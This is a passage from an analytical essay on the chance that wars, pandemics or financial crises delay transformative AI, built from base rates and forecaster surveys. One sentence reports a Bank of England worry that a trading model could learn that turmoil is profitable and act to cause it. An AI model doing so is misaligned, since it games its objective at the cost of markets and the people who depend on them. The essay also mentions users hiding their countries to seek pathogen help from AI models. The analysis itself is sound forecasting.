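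Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted only one depression in about 200 years of American history, the Great Depression. They chose it because patent applications fell by over 40% and didn't regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. The 2008 crisis doesn't meet that test. If crises on the scale of 2008 are counted, at a 20% chance per decade, the chance of at least one within 20 years is 36%.

### Objections and replies

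Critics concentrated on whether each estimate really assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded.

Taiwan was the clearest example. One of the earlier steps was a massive expansion of chip production. After that, Taiwan would probably make a smaller share of the chips, so a war there would do less to stop AI. The two conceded that their odds might be tied too closely to where chip factories were in 2023.

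Another objection was about timing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only about a 1% chance that all five technical steps would succeed by 2043. If they did, success would probably come just before the deadline, leaving hardly any time for a war to interfere afterwards. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that the technical steps give the chance that the world would be on track if nothing derailed it, and the later steps give the chance that something derails it at any time before 2043. This reading is coherent, and it is the one that makes their figures comparable with a base rate. But it fits awkwardly with their argument that AGI would provoke wars, since most of the 20 years would pass before AGI existed. They answered that AGI would exist for quite some time before it became cheap and widespread enough to count as transformative.

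The critics also pointed out that the ten steps include shocks that slow AI but none that speed it up. If an international race, a scientific breakthrough by early AI and an investment boom each had a 5% chance of putting AI on track when it otherwise wouldn't have been, the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 would be about 14%, over 30 times the original estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that including such events was reasonable and would give much higher numbers. A war could destroy factories, but a war scare could also increase government spending on AI, so the base rate of shocks is not the same as the chance of a delay.

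The three shock steps only lowered the paper's estimate from 0.7% to 0.4%. Most of its pessimism came from the technical steps, such as the 16% chance that AI would do a person's work for under $25 an hour.

That wider forecast of 0.4% now looks far too confident. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought early AI was unlikely to greatly speed up further progress, but METR's finding that development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is evidence against this. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mother Jones reports that some commentators who used to doubt such scenarios have partly changed their minds. The 2023 forecast could still turn out right, because the outcome it considers unlikely requires cheap robots and the automation of almost all physical work, not just office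 work and research. Naam also finds that the gap between AI's performance in real work and the fast forecasts widened between June and October.

### Do newer forecasts allow for a war?

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China could well attack Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, before the Chinese or American government takes very advanced AI seriously. AI forecasters generally assume that a war between the two countries over Taiwan would be about AI. In the AI 2027 scenario, for example, Chinese leaders consider an invasion or blockade only in response to America's lead in computing power. The essay cites Manifold odds of about 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, and describes the 2027 figure as a little high. It recommends that forecasters state clearly when they leave out such shocks and estimate how likely they are.

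The AI Futures Project has met the first request but not the second. Before August 2026, its published materials implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns unrelated to technology, but its forecasters hadn't thought much about this, and some were assuming the opposite. In August it announced that its forecasts would from then on describe what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, which the forecasters considered more informative than estimating the likelihood of various slowdowns. Their listed corrections to the model cover things like data shortages and unknown flaws in the model itself. The forecast therefore excludes a war over Taiwan, and anyone who wants the chance that AI actually arrives by a given date has to account for the risk of war separately.

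The newest forecast, from November, assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". That wording doesn't cover a war or pandemic, since neither would be a deliberate slowdown, but the August rule presumably still applies.

Leaving shocks out makes little difference to a forecast for 2027. The chance of a major shock in the next twelve months is about 4.9%. If a forecast that ignored shocks gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher within the year, and every shock prevented it, the corrected figure would be between 47% and 48%. The essay about Taiwan also concedes that its argument is weaker for anyone confident that superintelligence will be close before 2030.

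Shocks matter for the slower paths in these forecasts. In August, Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures forecasters, gave a 20% chance that AI would not fully automate coding until after January 2035. That would leave more than eight years for a shock to occur, and the chance of at least one would be about a third. Geopolitical experts are more used to considering shocks and advanced AI together. Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, a survey of nearly 450 of them in late 2025, includes both a war over Taiwan and AI that matches or surpasses human abilities among its scenarios for the next ten years.

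### From a shock to a delay

A major shock need not delay AI. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, and private investment in AI companies more than doubled the following year. An invasion of Taiwan could delay AI even if the United States stayed out and no great-power war occurred. The earlier estimates give a 20% chance of a full-scale invasion over ten years and a 9% chance of one that leads to a war between the United States and China, which leaves about an 11% chance of an invasion without such a war. Counting these invasions as major shocks would raise the chance of at least one major shock in ten years from 39% to about 45%.

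As a rough estimate, the chance that at least one shock delays AI by years is about 25% over ten years, if 75% of great-power wars and invasions of Taiwan cause such a delay, along with 25% of global financial crises and 10% of severe pandemics. The 75% is what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed for severe wars in their 2023 paper. The other two shares are guesses, lower than the paper's because it counted only rarer and worse events. War over Taiwan or between great powers makes up almost three quarters of the total chance. The total is close to the paper's 23% per decade, partly because it uses the same assumption about war.

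The length of the delay is even less certain. The essay about Taiwan quotes one estimate that other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production could fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. A 20-month delay would hardly change a forecast for the 2040s, but a 15-year delay would outlast every takeoff window considered here.

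## Do past frequencies still hold in a world changed by AI?

The 39% chance of at least one major shock in the next ten years is based mostly on past frequencies. If AI doubled the combined annual rate, the chance would rise to 63%, and if AI halved the rate, it would fall to 22%. Past frequencies are probably a good guide for about the next five years, and for longer for pandemics that begin in animals. They are a poor guide to the later years of an AI takeoff, when AI could change how countries fight and how quickly they gain or lose power.

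### Reasons to trust the record

Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff called their 2009 history of financial crises *This Time Is Different* because investors and officials had repeatedly said something like it before crises. In 2003, four years before the worst financial crisis since the 1930s began, the Nobel laureate Robert Lucas said that economists had solved the problem of preventing depressions "for all practical purposes".

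Confident claims about disease and war have fared no better. In 1972 the virologists Macfarlane Burnet and David White wrote that the future of infectious disease would most likely be "very dull". Doctors described the first cases of AIDS in 1981. Norman Angell's *The Great Illusion* (1910) convinced many readers that trade had made war between industrial countries pointless. He was arguably right, but industrial countries still went to war in 1914.

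Predictions of disaster have failed too, which matters more here because most arguments about AI point towards more danger. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said that if the nuclear arms race continued, some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years. It continued, and nobody used one. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs containing chlorine in 2007, so the forecast may have been technically correct, but nothing like a mass-casualty biological or nuclear attack took place.

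A specific story also tends to sound more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely this was to happen along with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's estimate was more than three times higher, although a break for any reason must be at least as likely as a break with an invasion. The same problem affects a story in which China blockades Taiwan because an American company is about to build superintelligence, since each detail makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to happen exactly as described.

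All this is weaker evidence than it looks, because people remember failed predictions better than correct ones. For example, a 1950 prediction that rich countries were entering an era without banking crises would have been right for over twenty years.

### Reasons to expect change

Banking crises disappeared from advanced economies for decades and then returned, and great-power war has probably become rarer since 1945. New laws and weapons seem to explain much of both changes, and AI could lead to more new laws and weapons within a few years. In a paper on international security, OpenAI researchers argue that nobody has the institutions or experience to deal with "a century of military science occurring every decade".

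The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports experts' estimates, collected in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 2% chance of one by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Experts attributed about 30% of the total risk of catastrophes this large to AI in the slow case and about two thirds in the rapid one.

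Dividing 2% by 30% suggests a total risk of about 7% from all causes if progress is slow. The median expert gave 15% for rapid progress, about twice as high. Dividing one median by another is crude, and such a catastrophe would be far worse than a major shock, but a factor of about two is a useful reference point.

A survey of 272 experts by MIT researchers had more alarming results. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts thought 18 of 24 AI risks were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. These results are harder to use because any loss above $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can do that much damage.

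### War

The main argument that AI makes great-power war more likely is that a country may attack pre-emptively if it fears a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. The 80,000 Hours profile describes this as a commitment problem, in which a deal that suits both countries today may not last if one is gaining power much faster than the other. An AI system that could find or disable a rival's nuclear weapons would be especially dangerous because it would remove the deterrent that probably explains much of the peace since 1945.

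Rivalry over chips adds to the danger around Taiwan. In 2025 the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that American export controls make an attack more tempting, because China loses less from the destruction of TSMC's factories if it can't buy their best chips. But the United States now has more to lose than it did ten years ago, so its threat to defend Taiwan should be more believable.

AI could also make war less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that very advanced AI could largely end scarcity as a source of conflict and help governments share information and monitor arms control agreements. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that developing such AI faster could make relations between rivals more stable. In *Superintelligence Strategy*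 (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, because countries that can cripple each other's data centres gain little by rushing towards dominance.

The argument that abundance would reduce war is weak for the war forecasters worry about most, one over Taiwan, because China's claim is about territory and national identity. Better monitoring would help only once rivals had an agreement to monitor. Sabotage could deter a race, but an attack on a data centre could also start a war. The reasons to expect more war also apply earlier, while one side is pulling ahead, whereas abundance would come near the end of a takeoff, if at all. AI therefore seems more likely to raise the rate of great-power war than to lower it over the next ten years.

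Nobody has measured how much AI changes the past frequencies of these events. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) studies whether smaller wars make a great-power war more likely in an age of advanced AI, but it doesn't estimate the risk of a great-power war. Experts in the MIT survey gave a 16.6% chance that an AI arms race would cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, but the survey used the same loose definition of catastrophe.

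In a 2023 forecast, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave 20-year probabilities of 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war. These combine to 37% if the two are independent. The forecasters raised the total to 40% because of AI, which implies multiplying the annual rate by about 1.1. This adjustment is the judgement of two people, neither of whom is a specialist in war.

### Pandemics

AI could make it easier to create dangerous viruses. Scientists have already used it to produce new ones (Guerra 2026, *Newly created viruses are a warning*). Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude models for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins (Kaelber 2026, *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*). These cases are evidence that some people want such help, but not that they could have used it to start an epidemic.

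The most useful numbers come from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates.

Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios in which LLMs had gained a particular ability by early 2026. For scenarios in which AI helped non-experts make a live influenza virus, they also estimated the risk with safeguards in place. The table shows some of the experts' median answers, along with the ten-year probability if the risk stayed at the 2028 level:

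| Assumption | Risk in 2028 | Ten-year probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3% |
| LLMs match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% | 14% |
| LLMs enable half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most capable models private and prevent users from getting around the restrictions on them, and governments would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. In the experts' answers, these measures together removed about 90% of the added risk, so the answers depended almost as much on whether governments and companies acted as on what the models could do. A company that published a capable model for anyone to download would undo the safeguards on AI models.

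The superforecasters gave similar answers to the experts. Most respondents thought LLMs would not match the best virologists until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in April 2025, according to a test by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. If the experts meant their answers literally, their estimate of the 2028 risk should then have risen to 1.5%.

A later survey suggests it didn't. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3 had passed the test. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition now also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The respondents were different, so the comparison isn't exact. But forecasters may have found a fivefold increase in risk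 easier to believe when the AI capability behind it was hypothetical.

The same survey covered a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Among those with internet access only, 6.6% completed all three, compared with 5.2% of those who could also use LLMs. The median forecasts had been 12% and 27%, respectively. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

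The trial tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones are better. NDTV Profit reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that the laboratory protocols AI models write for work with bacteria and viruses became much more feasible between 2024 and 2026. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the LLMs of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk, but those models are older than the ones in the trial.

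Righetti estimates the risk from individual attackers and very small groups with a model that multiplies six quantities, such as how many people could make a virus and how many would try. In this model, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. Eleven reviewers gave median estimates of 0.1% without this help from AI and 0.6% with it. Righetti also helped write the 2025 survey, so these numbers are not independent of it.

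Most epidemics of this kind would be too small to be major shocks. A pandemic today would have to kill at least 8 million people to be as deadly as COVID-19, about 80 times the survey's threshold. About 4% of epidemics that reach 100,000 deaths grow that large, according to the curve that Marani and colleagues fitted to historical epidemics. Righetti's model gives about a 5% chance that an epidemic started by a lone attacker kills over 10 million.

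If that is right, raising the risk of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5% a year adds only about 0.05 percentage points to the 1.9% annual rate of severe pandemics. But designed viruses could spread more easily than natural ones. If a quarter of the additional epidemics became as deadly as COVID-19, they would add 0.3 points, multiplying the annual rate by about 1.2. If all of them did, the rate would be multiplied by about 1.6, and the ten-year probability would be 26%, compared with 17% now.

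AI could also help prevent pandemics. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) describes proposals by a commission of former American policymakers to use AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis, drugs and vaccines, and for checking DNA orders. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, expect AI to help attackers faster than defenders, because physical defences can't improve as fast as software. They are probably right about deliberate attacks. But better defences would also work against natural pandemics, which make up most of the risk. Preventing about one natural pandemic in six would offset the 0.3 points.

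### Financial crises

Heavy borrowing to build data centres is the most immediate way AI could make a financial crisis more likely, but automated trading could also do so. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within half an hour, while trading programs sold to one another. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that if many firms relied on similar AI models, they could take the same positions and sell at once in a panic. Its officials also worried that a trading model could learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it.

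Sudden price falls alone rarely cause banking crises, and the 2010 flash crash did no lasting damage. Automated trading would matter more if it forced heavily indebted funds to sell when prices were already falling. Cybercrime is a smaller concern. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, a sum too small to threaten the banking system.

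Faster economic growth would make debts easier to repay. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each of five groups, including academic economists and AI company employees, expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical official and private medium-term forecasts.

Sufi and Taylor's model gives a rough idea of how much this would help. Five years of the extra half point of growth would make the economy about 2.5% larger. If private debt is about 150% of GDP and borrowing doesn't change, the debt-to-GDP ratio would be almost 4 points lower. In the model, a 12-point drop in that ratio roughly halves the chance of a crisis, so a 4-point drop would cut it by about a fifth.

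But the AI boom could cancel that effect. Four points of American GDP is about $1.2 trillion, and the largest data-centre companies are issuing bonds at a rate of over $305 billion a year. Ignoring repayments, they would borrow $1.2 trillion in about four years, before counting others who borrow because they expect faster growth. Investors could also be disappointed. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, economists gave only a 14% chance that AI would follow the survey's rapid scenario by 2030, and even in that scenario they expected changes within the range of historical experience.

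AI could therefore raise or lower the rate of financial crises. Because the borrowing has already begun, a factor slightly above 1, perhaps 1.2, seems right. None of these surveys asked about banking crises, so this number is a judgement.

### Adjusting a base rate

To adjust a base rate, multiply the annual rate r by a factor m before converting it into a window probability for t years:

adjusted window probability = 1 − e^(−m × r × t)

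The 15% ten-year chance of a great-power war corresponds to a rate of 1.63% a year. If AI doubles the rate to 3.25%, the ten-year probability is 1 − e^(−0.325), or 28%. The table repeats this calculation with the rate multiplied by factors from 0.5 to 3. Like the 39% figure, the last column accounts for wars that set off financial crises.

| Factor | Great-power war | Severe pandemic | Global financial crisis | At least one |
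|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 9% | 11% | 22% |
| 1 | 15% | 17% | 20% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 24% | 28% | 52% |
| 2 | 28% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| 3 | 39% | 43% | 49% | 77% |

Tripling all three rates would only about double the total, from 39% to 77%.

The factor need not be the same for each kind of shock. Applying a factor of 1.2 to the rates of pandemics and of financial crises not caused by war, and leaving the rate of war unchanged, gives about a 43% chance of at least one shock over ten years. That is a small change compared with the uncertainty in the rates.

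### How an adjustment can count AI twice

The war estimate is not adjusted for AI (a factor of 1) because people who forecast a war over Taiwan already know about AI and the chip factories. The record since 1945 suggests a probability of about 13% over ten years for all great-power wars. The 15% estimate, which relies on forecasts about Taiwan, is about 1.2 times that. Multiplying it by 1.5 would give 22%, which would mean that today's dangers had increased the post-war rate by 75%.

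It isn't clear how much of AI's effect the Taiwan forecasts include. In the Atlantic Council's survey, the same respondents considered both a war over Taiwan and human-level AI within ten years. But Metaculus forecasters estimating the chance of an invasion before 2035 may expect much slower AI progress than Lifland and colleagues do. Someone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 could reasonably multiply the war rate by another 1.2, which gives 18%.

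Market prices can also lead forecasters to count a risk twice. The interest rate of almost 18% on CoreWeave's bonds already reflects investors' fear that AI revenue will disappoint. A forecaster who estimates the chance of default from that rate and then raises the estimate because AI is risky counts this fear twice. The 20% estimate for financial crises comes from the historical record rather than market prices, so it is fair to adjust it for the AI boom.

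### How far ahead to trust the record

Early in an AI takeoff, the conditions behind the base rates will be much as they are now. Armies will have mostly the same weapons, banks will follow mostly the same rules, and companies will still need years to build chip factories. The unadjusted 22% chance of at least one shock is therefore a reasonable estimate for the next five years. For people who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, the record is a reasonable guide for a shorter time, perhaps two or three years.

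The record of natural pandemics should stay useful the longest. Smarter AI wouldn't quickly change the farming, hunting and travel that help new viruses reach people and spread. Better vaccines could reduce deaths, but the chance that a new virus starts spreading in 2036 is probably close to what it is today.

Wars and financial crises depend more on how fast power and wealth shift. If the chance of war depends on how much the balance of power changes, and AI compresses ten years of change into two, those two years would have a 15% chance of war, the usual figure for a decade, instead of about 3%. That fivefold increase is well beyond the range in the table.

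Forecasters can allow for this by using different rates for different parts of the window. If the combined rate stays at 4.9% a year for five years and then changes by a factor m for the next five, the ten-year probability is 1 − e^(−0.049 × (5 + 5m)). With m between 0.5 and 3, the result ranges from 31% to 63%, and the estimate for the first five years remains 22%. Forecasters who expect a takeoff in the late 2030s would start the uncertain part later, so their range would be narrower.

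Even a factor of 3 may be too small for the last years of a takeoff. A country with an overwhelming lead in AI could make great-power war almost impossible, because no other state could hope to win. But the years in which it was gaining that lead could be the most dangerous since 1945. We can't tell from any past period which effect would be larger.
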